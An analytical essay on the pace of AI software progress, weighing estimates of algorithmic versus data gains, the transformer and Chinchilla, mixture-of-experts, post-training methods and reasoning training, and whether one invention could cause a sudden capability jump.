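A formula that depends only on compute and date also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. The 61-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found shows how wrong that assumption can be. Parker Whitfill has argued that it could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one ninth of the rate one of Ho's papers found.

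Training aimed at the benchmarks can also inflate measured software progress. A developer who trains a model on many questions like those in a popular exam will raise its score more than its useful ability. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing benchmarks that developers advertise with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised ones, equal to less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. This suggests only a modest bias, although the test can't detect a narrowness that all benchmarks share.

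The treatment of post-training has the opposite effect. Public data on how much compute developers use for it is so scarce that no estimate captures it fully, and the best-known one excludes it. Reasoning training, which drove much of the improvement since 2024, is therefore mostly missing from the lower figures. Reasoning models also often use more compute on each answer, so a model that takes little compute to train but a lot to run can look more efficient than it is.

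These faults mean the exact figures deserve little trust. But methods with different weaknesses all give gains of several times a year, and a simple comparison supports this. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 and does much better on MMLU, an older exam. Ho estimates that this amounts to a gain of 2× to 5× a year. For frontier models, 3× and 10× a year seem like reasonable low and high cases, though they aren't hard limits.

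### Better algorithms or better data?

A rate of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made to their algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its software would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ in many ways, but both models are recognisably transformers.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have mostly improved the training data. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He says their architecture and training setup are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is so much better that matching it with Llama 2's data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and exam-style questions, chosen to resemble the tasks people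 use to test models. Developers also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites to train agents.

Millidge admits that his case rests more on experience than on evidence. He proposed an experiment that would train old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a small version in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7× gain.

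Replacing both at once gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would give 44×, so the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap. The yearly rate is about half the usual estimate of 3×. Patel and Han give several reasons for this gap. Some improvements help only in large runs or with long texts, and their experiment had neither. Their largest run used about one 400,000th of the compute estimated for DeepSeek-R1. They also left out expert-written and artificial data, so they did not test much of what Millidge had in mind.

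The split of gains between better data and better recipes may be different for full-size models. Small models have limited capacity, so they benefit a lot from filtering out useless text, whereas large models can absorb more of everything. Many recipe changes also exist to stop huge training runs from failing, and these may be essential to a large run even if they save no compute in a small one.

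Better data can't explain all of the measured progress either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measured how well models predict text, which better training data improves much less than it improves exam scores, and still found gains of 3× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of those gains to a few inventions whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

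*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) sorts the improvements into five categories. The first is the core learning algorithm, where Byrnes thinks everything since 2018, apart from the transformer and getting its basic settings right, adds up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. The second is techniques for handling long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. The third is better data. The fourth is optimisations for particular hardware, which take constant work but have a ceiling, since no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. The fifth covers changes such as reasoning training, tools and image handling. These gave models new abilities, and he doesn't think a single efficiency figure describes them well. One reader objected that reasoning training does have a multiplier, because a small model with it can match a larger one without it.

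Byrnes uses these categories to dispute Amodei's figure of 4× a year. At that rate, the gains would total more than 16,000× over the roughly seven years Amodei has worked on transformers, and even a generous reading of his remarks implies at least 3,000×. Byrnes can't find improvements that add up to anything like this, and he suspects double-counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60%. An engineer might call the recovery a 1.5× algorithmic gain. An outsider would see only more compute used at the same efficiency as before, and multiplying that growth in compute by the engineer's 1.5× would count the gain twice.

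Amodei's wording partly supports this charge. He cites an older estimate of 1.68× a year, the rate Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, and says it leaves out "efficiency and hardware" before offering his own 4×. His figure therefore seems to include them. The comparison over seven years is weaker, because Amodei was guessing at the current rate and may believe that progress was slower before. Byrnes also concedes that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it. After readers pointed out advances he had missed, he raised his own estimate for the core algorithm from 3–5× to 10×. It is safest not to multiply Amodei's 4× by growth in compute as if the two were independent.

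Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's project for training a small chatbot cheaply. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat reached the same level on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600× less. Byrnes suggests this reduction might break down into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the learning algorithm, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from data.

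The total is solid, but he guessed the breakdown to fit it. If the breakdown is roughly right, algorithms and data together gave a 40× gain, or about 1.7× a year. That is close to Patel and Han's result and far below most of the observational estimates. It is also a catch-up figure, which makes its low value more surprising. Both cases involve tiny models, so they may miss advances that help only at scale. They also include little of the distillation and reasoning training that helped recent models.

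If most of the gains came from data, the record gives less support to the idea that one invention could transform today's models, because data tends to improve through a lot of paid work on one subject after another. Millidge took this as a reason to expect slower progress towards AGI, since a system with a truly general ability to learn wouldn't need experts to cover every skill. But a yearly average is poor evidence for or against sudden jumps, because ten small improvements can produce the same rate as a single large one.

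### How much progress is a sudden gain worth?

Suppose frontier training compute grows 5× a year and software improves 3× a year. Effective compute then grows 15× a year, and after *t* years it has grown by 15ᵗ. A sudden gain of *G* delivers at once what would otherwise have taken

*t* = ln *G* / ln 15

years. For a 10× gain this is 2.30 / 2.71, or 0.85 years, which is about 10 months. If software improves 10× a year, effective compute grows 50× and the same gain is worth only about 7 months. Faster ordinary progress makes a sudden advance less valuable, because developers would have reached the same point soon anyway.

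Progress on the ECI gives another way to express this. If the best score rises by 15 points a year, the conversion is as follows:

| Sudden gain | Software improves 3× a year | Software improves 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 months, 4 points | 2 months, 3 points |
| 10× | 10 months, 13 points | 7 months, 9 points |
| 1,000× | 2.6 years, 38 points | 1.8 years, 26 points |

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra as the leader in September 2026, with 166 points. A 2× gain would add about three points, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

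Because the formula uses logarithms, even large disagreements about the yearly rate have a limited effect. A 10× gain is worth 12 months at the low end of Ho's interval (2× a year) and 5 months at the high end (50× a year). Figures from Ho and colleagues' paper allow a rough check without assuming how fast compute grows. With their *k* of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, and the frontier moved by 0.55 units a year. A 10× gain is therefore worth about 8 months, or between 6 and 10 depending on which Llama family is used to estimate *k*.

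The growth rate of compute is the least certain input. Developers do not publish the training compute of closed 2026 models, so outsiders cannot confirm that it still grows 5× a year. If compute growth had slowed to 2× a year, with software improving 3× a year, a 10× gain would equal about 15 months of progress.

The calculation also assumes that capability keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that the gain is as large in a frontier training run as in the experiments where it was found. It leaves out the time needed to test the idea and train a new model. A more efficient training method doesn't improve existing models, so the jump would come with the next training run, which need not be larger than the last. The calculation also doesn't cover advances that give models an ability they lacked.

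A 10× gain lends some support to the argument that danger could arrive suddenly, but doesn't settle it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, always did. A 10× gain could carry a model across a threshold like that, but ordinary progress would probably do so within a year. A 1,000× gain could bring forward two years or more of progress and leave defenders without the time they had expected.

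Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. If he is right, the usual rate of software progress may already include occasional 10× advances, so adding another on top of the trend could count it twice. To improve faster than the trend, a developer would need several 10× advances in quick succession, or a single advance far larger than usual.

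## Have single inventions in training ever produced a sudden jump?

A few inventions produced most of the measured efficiency gains in pretraining, but none of them delivered its full benefit at once. The transformer was several times as efficient as its predecessor in small training runs and is probably hundreds of times as efficient in large ones, but developers needed years of growing budgets to get the larger gain. A comparable invention could now take effect sooner because large chip clusters already exist. However, it would have to improve on the transformer, which is much more efficient than the architecture it replaced.

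### The transformer

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token it calculates how much of the memory to erase, what to add and what to use for its next prediction. Because the memory doesn't grow with the text, details from early in a long text tend to get lost. The network also can't process a token until it has finished the previous one. This wastes much of the capacity of a modern chip, which is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once.

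Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google removed the running memory in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and lets each token draw on any of them directly, a process called attention. For every token it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, each a list of numbers. The weight that token *i* gives to an earlier token *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

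where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all tokens up to *i*. The output for token *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A pronoun can therefore draw on a name hundreds of words earlier without passing the information through every word in between. The training program has the whole text from the start, so the chip can process all the positions in parallel. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

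Scher and colleagues cite a 7.2× gain for the transformer from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which gives a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. The 7.2× is a single figure for published models of many sizes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the gain grows with compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes their early results as 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an extrapolated gain of about 91× at the compute of the original 2017 transformer.

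These figures leave out some of the transformer's advantages. They count operations, so they don't include the time that parallel processing saves. Gundlach and colleagues also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which are too short for the transformer to benefit much from its better use of long texts.

### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that favoured larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow at roughly the same rate. Under one of their fitted formulas, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 2.8 times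 larger and use 3.5 times as much text.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Chinchilla used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, but was trained on four times as much text. It did better on most tests and beat Gopher by about seven percentage points on the MMLU exam. Here a better idea clearly produced a better model without a larger training run, although DeepMind still had to train that model from scratch.

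The correction also helps more as training compute grows. The gain over Kaplan's rule, calculated from a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, is only about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP. It rises to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute frontier in 2023, and to roughly 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Real developers probably gained less than this, because they did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly. Under the rule, GPT-3 would have had about 500 billion weights for the compute OpenAI used, but it had 175 billion. Applying the same formulas to GPT-3's actual size and training text gives a possible saving of about 3×, compared with 11× if OpenAI had followed the rule. *Algorithmic progress in language models* equates the correction to 8 to 16 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

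In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake took two years to find because it mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs. If he is right, the growth in compute made the discovery both possible and valuable.

### Mixture-of-experts

In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, every token passes through all the weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can therefore store much more knowledge without a proportional increase in computation per token.

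Researchers disagree about how much training compute this saves. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons and settled on a gain of at most about 2×. Forethought cites two papers on how the method scales, one with an estimate of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other with 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both papers the gain grows with compute, yet the higher estimate is for a run with a hundredth of the compute, so the two estimates can't both be right.

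It is hard to compare mixture-of-experts models fairly with dense ones. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about Gundlach and colleagues' paper, pointed out that the two kinds of model need different amounts of training text at the same compute. A study that doesn't tune each kind separately will therefore underestimate the benefit of using experts.

Whatever its true size, the gain from mixture-of-experts models arrived gradually. Google researchers published a large model of this kind in 2017, but the design became common in leading open models only years later. DeepSeek-V3 combined it with a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful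 chips. This elevenfold saving came from several improvements together, and the two models also had different training data.

### How much of the gain came from two inventions?

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that pretraining became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with ablations, in which they replaced components of a modern transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The transformer had only 3.6 million weights. The target error was 5.3, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

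Most of the efficiency gains were small. The largest, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers to keep them stable. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, gave 1.67×. A new way of representing word order gave 1.44×, and a new activation function, the formula applied inside each layer, gave 1.17×. Different schedules for reducing the size of the weight adjustments changed efficiency by less than 5%.

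The improvements also overlapped. If their separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as one built in the style of 2017, but it measured only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Combining the gains that researchers claim for separate inventions is therefore likely to overstate what a few of them would do together.

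At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to 76×, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes to see whether the advantage grew. For each design they fitted the error *L* to the training compute *C*:

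*L* = 1.9 + *A* · *C*⁻ᵅ

The 1.9 is the error that no amount of compute removes. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs compute proportional to *C*¹·³⁹, since 0.093/0.067 is about 1.39. The transformer's gain therefore grows as *C*⁰·³⁹, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one, which suggests that later refinements barely changed how well the design scales.

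Extrapolated to 2023 compute, the gain is 352× for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7× for the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6× for everything else together. These multiply to roughly 3,360×. Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale, where a 10× gain counts as half of a 100× gain.

The share has changed little between versions of the paper, although the total has changed a lot. Forethought quotes a total of 21,400× from an early version, and the researchers' summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, gives the share as 91%. The total is 6,930× in the version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, and 3,360× in a later revision.

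| Version | Total gain | Share from the two inventions | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 2025 | 21,400× | 91% | 2025 compute, 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| ICML, 2026 | 6,930× | Close to 90% | 2023 |
| Later revision | 3,360× | 88% | 2023 compute, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |

Part of the fall comes from the earlier end point, since the gains grow with compute. In the early version, the gain of 21,400× shrinks to 155× if every model trains with the same 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Forethought notes that nearly all of the 155× still comes from the transformer. In the revision, the gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP might be only 20×, less than the 32× improvement in computer chips that Moore's law predicts over ten years.

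All the large totals depend on a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 frontier, and the final experiments took three days on eight old chips. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485× to 35,860×, and a less careful way of varying it gives 17× to 2.16 million×. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to tune large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

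The 88% share is more trustworthy than the total, because the two inventions accounted for most of the gain in every one of these checks. But the study didn't test changes in training data or anything that happens after pretraining, such as reasoning training. It supports the idea that a few inventions dominated progress in pretraining, but not in AI as a whole.

### Why steady progress can hide a single invention

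*Algorithmic progress in language models* finds no clear fall in the rate of progress after the transformer's release, though one might expect a spike and then a fall if the transformer was such a large advance. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the study, said in MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* that algorithmic progress had probably continued at a roughly constant rate.

Byrnes gives an example of how a single invention could produce the same pattern. Suppose developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing until 2025 except to train larger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the 2025 scale as it was in 2018, a researcher who uses the LSTM as the reference will measure another tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, even though nobody invented anything after the switch.

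Whether there seems to be any progress can depend on the reference chosen. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to dense transformers. A fast historical trend is therefore weak evidence that developers have a steady supply of new inventions, and equally weak evidence that the next one will be small.

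However, scale can't explain everything. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its post even though training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely cause. Some improvements may fade with scale. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering training data helps small models, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

### Few inventions, but not sudden ones

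This history gives some support to people who expect one invention to transform AI. Two inventions improved pretraining efficiency more than all the others in the study combined, and one of them, the transformer, accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Josephson reaches a similar view from a review of published work and some small experiments. He estimates that the transformer gives a 10× to 50× gain at large scale. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5× in a model with 165 million weights.

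But there were only two such inventions in eleven years, and the gains from both grew as budgets increased. Even the 91× gain extrapolated for 2017 would have taken time to exploit. A 91× gain at today's frontier would be a big jump, but it would equal only about 14 to 20 months of ordinary progress at the growth rates assumed earlier.

An advance that helps more at larger scales could cause a more sudden jump if someone discovered it late. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times. There could be undiscovered methods that likewise offer little in a small training run but a great deal in a frontier run. Each increase in compute might also make previously useless methods worthwhile.

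The imagined world is somewhat unrealistic, because developers might never have built such large clusters for an architecture that scaled as poorly as the LSTM. They built the real clusters because transformers kept improving with more compute. A new method would need to scale much better than the transformer to have the same effect. A method that was only slightly better would give a modest gain, even at the frontier.

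### From the 2017 paper to ChatGPT

ChatGPT came at the end of a long series of improvements that researchers could follow as they happened, though it looked like a sudden jump to most people. More than five years passed between the transformer paper in June 2017 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 took more than 10,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the 2017 paper. OpenAI then trained its models to follow instructions using human feedback, and released one through a simple chat page. The underlying model had finished training early in 2022, months before its release.

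Scott Alexander argues that existing data centres would shorten such a delay, which is plausible for the part of it spent on scaling. A laboratory that found something as good as the transformer wouldn't have to wait for chips, persuade investors that larger models were worthwhile, or discover that pretraining on general text is useful. It could test the idea at increasing sizes and then train a large model on a cluster it already owned.

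Large clusters also make good ideas easier to recognise, because developers can use them to run many medium-sized experiments. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its benefit was not obvious. It became important in later, larger models such as Google's PaLM.

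Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that such advances require experiments near the frontier. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest training runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have been an enormous amount of compute a few years ago. Both arguments suggest that a well-funded laboratory would identify a strong new method sooner today than in 2017.

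Other delays would remain. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and a very different architecture would need its own tuning. Engineers have adapted chips and software to the transformer, so a method that uses different operations might run slowly at first. Developers would also have to train a full-size model, teach it to follow instructions and test it. For a new pretraining method, one or two years from publication to a leading model seems more realistic than five, although no recent case of similar size exists to test this estimate. An advance that works on existing models could take much less time, as reasoning training did. A laboratory could also do most of this work without publishing anything, so the public might see a mature system without having seen any earlier paper on the method.

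### Progress in many small steps

Other fields have mostly improved more gradually. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Better algorithms contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware did. Improvements tended to be incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over years.

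Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This gain also came in several steps, as one network design after another took the lead. But an advance that helps mainly at larger scales would hardly affect this measure, because it tracks only progress in matching AlexNet.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, small improvements added up quickly. Programmers in this public contest try to train a small language model to a fixed error in the shortest time on eight H100 chips. The starting recipe took 45 minutes in 2024. By January 2025, after about twenty records, contestants had brought the time below three minutes, a 15-fold improvement in less than a year. No single change accounted for most of it. Byrnes notes that one 9% improvement came just from installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library.

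The contest measures time on one machine, so many of its gains come from using the chips better and would not show up in a count of operations. Such gains eventually reach the hardware ceiling that Byrnes describes. A small contest also allows hundreds of short trials, which would be impractical with a frontier model. Still, the contest weakens the assumption that rapid progress requires a single brilliant idea, because many ordinary ideas can have a similar effect when each trial takes minutes.

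### Possible successors to the transformer

Researchers have proposed many replacements for the transformer. Three of the best known are RWKV and Mamba, both from 2023, and xLSTM, from 2024. All three bring back the fixed-size memory of older networks such as the LSTM, but redesign it so that chips can do much of the training in parallel. They need less computation than transformers on very long texts because this memory doesn't grow with each new token.

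Their inventors reported that they matched or somewhat outperformed transformers of similar size. Most of the models they tested had a few billion weights or fewer, although the RWKV team trained one with 14 billion. Models that rely on a fixed memory still struggle to reproduce exact details from a long text, which models with attention do well. Developers have therefore tended to combine the two. In 2025, Nvidia released Nemotron models that mix Mamba layers with attention, and Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which combines attention with a related kind of fixed memory.

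So far these designs look like useful refinements, mainly for long texts, rather than a jump like the transformer's in 2017. They may not match the transformer at the frontier just because they match it at a few billion weights, and the LSTM comparison shows how much a small difference in slope can matter at that scale. But a successor that scaled much better should start to pull ahead in medium-sized runs. If its advantage grew at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, a design that equalled its rival in one run would be almost six times as efficient after a hundredfold increase in compute.

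## How much have methods applied after pretraining added to existing models?

In 2024 OpenAI trained an existing model to reason at length before answering, which improved its science and maths test results about as much as using ten times the compute in its original training would have. The extra training probably took less than a fifth of the original training compute. This is the closest example so far of the kind of advance the argument depends on, a large gain from one new method without a much larger training run. But the first reasoning models were not dangerous when they were released. OpenAI first treated a model as a High biological risk ten months later, after several more improvements. Older post-training methods, such as learning from human feedback, used even less compute, but most of them helped with a narrower range of tasks.

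### Learning from human feedback

After pretraining, a model only continues text. If someone types a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, because either can follow a question on a web page. OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT, released in January 2022. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

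People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that the additional training took about 0.31% as much compute as pretraining. On many standard language tests, though, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3. The additional training mostly made it easier to use what the model had already learned.

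### Chain of thought, tools and scaffolds

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a model that must answer immediately has little room for intermediate steps. In 2022, Google researchers showed their PaLM model a few problems worked out step by step and let it write out its own steps before answering. On a test of school maths problems, this prompt raised the score of the version with 62 billion weights more than increasing the model's size to 540 billion weights did. The method needed no extra training, although it could make answers ten times as long. It usually helped larger models more.

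Tools make up for particular weaknesses. Toolformer, a 2023 model with 6.7 billion weights, learned to call programs including a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a translator. It beat GPT-3 on tests of maths, facts and dates, but it did not get significantly better at translation, even with the translator.

A scaffold can run a model many times and combine the results. One called LATS has a model propose several actions, try them, score the outcomes and return to the most promising one. With LATS, GPT-3.5 outscored a plainly prompted GPT-4 on a programming test, using about 80 times as much computation per problem. Other scaffolds let GPT-4 do things it couldn't do as a plain text model, such as running a chemical synthesis on laboratory robots. Even with scaffolds, early agents failed at some tasks related to self-replication, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet, though they could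 find a password in a file system.

The underlying model's quality matters more as scaffolds become more complex. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that simple additions yield less as models improve, while elaborate ones with many steps and tools can yield more. They cite Google's Big Sleep, which in 2024 became the first agent built on a language model to discover a previously unknown software flaw. They also cite a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in 2025. A scaffold that was harmless with one model could therefore become dangerous with its successor, even if nobody invented anything new.

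### Converting these gains into training compute

To compare methods that help with very different tasks, Davidson and colleagues expressed each method's benefit as a compute-efficiency gain. They searched published results, without running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with the method beat a larger one without it. Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³, so on the tests where Toolformer did better, its tools provided a gain of at least 20×. Most of the methods they could measure gave gains of about 5× to 30×, and usually required less than 1% of the original training compute.

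| Method | Estimated gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | About 9× on several tests, less on others | None | Up to 10× |
| Several tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
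| Web browser (WebGPT) | About 13× on one question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26× on one maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Search scaffold (LATS) | Over 10× on one programming test | None | About 80× |

These figures are rough, partly because Toolformer and GPT-3 came from different developers and had different training data. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 before the Chinchilla rule was known, so it used roughly three times as much compute as necessary. Correcting for this would reduce Toolformer's figure from 20× to about 7×.

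The InstructGPT figure shows a deeper problem with measuring gains in terms of extra pretraining. More pretraining mainly makes a model better at continuing text, so a developer would need an impractical amount of it to match a model trained to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for tasks that a language model alone can't do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment.

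Multiplying the gains together would also be wrong, because some of these methods overlap and most improve only a few things, while more training compute tends to improve everything. Davidson and colleagues did not know how large the combined gain could be. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* attempted a forecast but concluded that the data was insufficient. It recommended experiments that combine methods and measure dangerous abilities directly.

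### How a model learns to reason

Chain-of-thought prompts brought out whatever reasoning the model had picked up from its training text. Reasoning training improves it. OpenAI released the first well-known result, o1-preview, in September 2024 and has not published its full method, but DeepSeek described its own in January 2025. The core of it is a loop:

1. The training program picks a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths problem or a programming task with tests.
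2. The model writes several attempts, each with its own chain of thought. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the weights to make the text of better-than-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely. Then it moves on to another question.

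In DeepSeek's version, called GRPO, step 4 gives attempt *i* a score of

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / sd(*r*)

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and sd is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to write a model solution or judge the reasoning. Habits such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake become more common because they lead to right answers more often.

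*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment about published training methods, lists four stages in a full training recipe. The developer first trains the model on some worked examples, then runs the loop, then trains the model to imitate the best of the resulting answers, and finally applies reinforcement learning to a wider range of requests.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates the gain from reasoning training in terms of pretraining compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, the likely starting point for o1, would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. Across GPQA and two maths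 tests, MATH and a mock version of the AIME competition, the gains for early reasoning models ranged from 1× to 100×, with about 10× in the middle.

### Was there a jump in 2024?

If reasoning training was worth 10×, the record of the best models should show it. These scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*:

| Model | Released | Reasoning training | ECI | Uncertainty interval |
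|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 | Fixed reference point |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 135.2 | 129.7–139.7 |
| GPT-4o, latest version | November 2024 | No | 129.8 | 120.6–133.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 139.3 | 135.2–141.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.2 | 131.4–139.3 |
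| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |

The index rose 4.2 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then 12.3 points in the six months to o1. This comparison exaggerates the jump. GPT-4 was itself a large advance and led the index for about a year, so it is an unusually high starting point. The same table lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, at 132.3, which makes o1's lead over earlier models smaller than the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests.

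The earlier trend is a better baseline. Before April 2024, the best score rose by about 8 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it would have risen 4 or 5 points between mid-2024 and December. It rose 10 or 12, depending on whether the count starts from Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So o1 was about 5 to 8 points above the old trend, or about eight to twelve months ahead of it.

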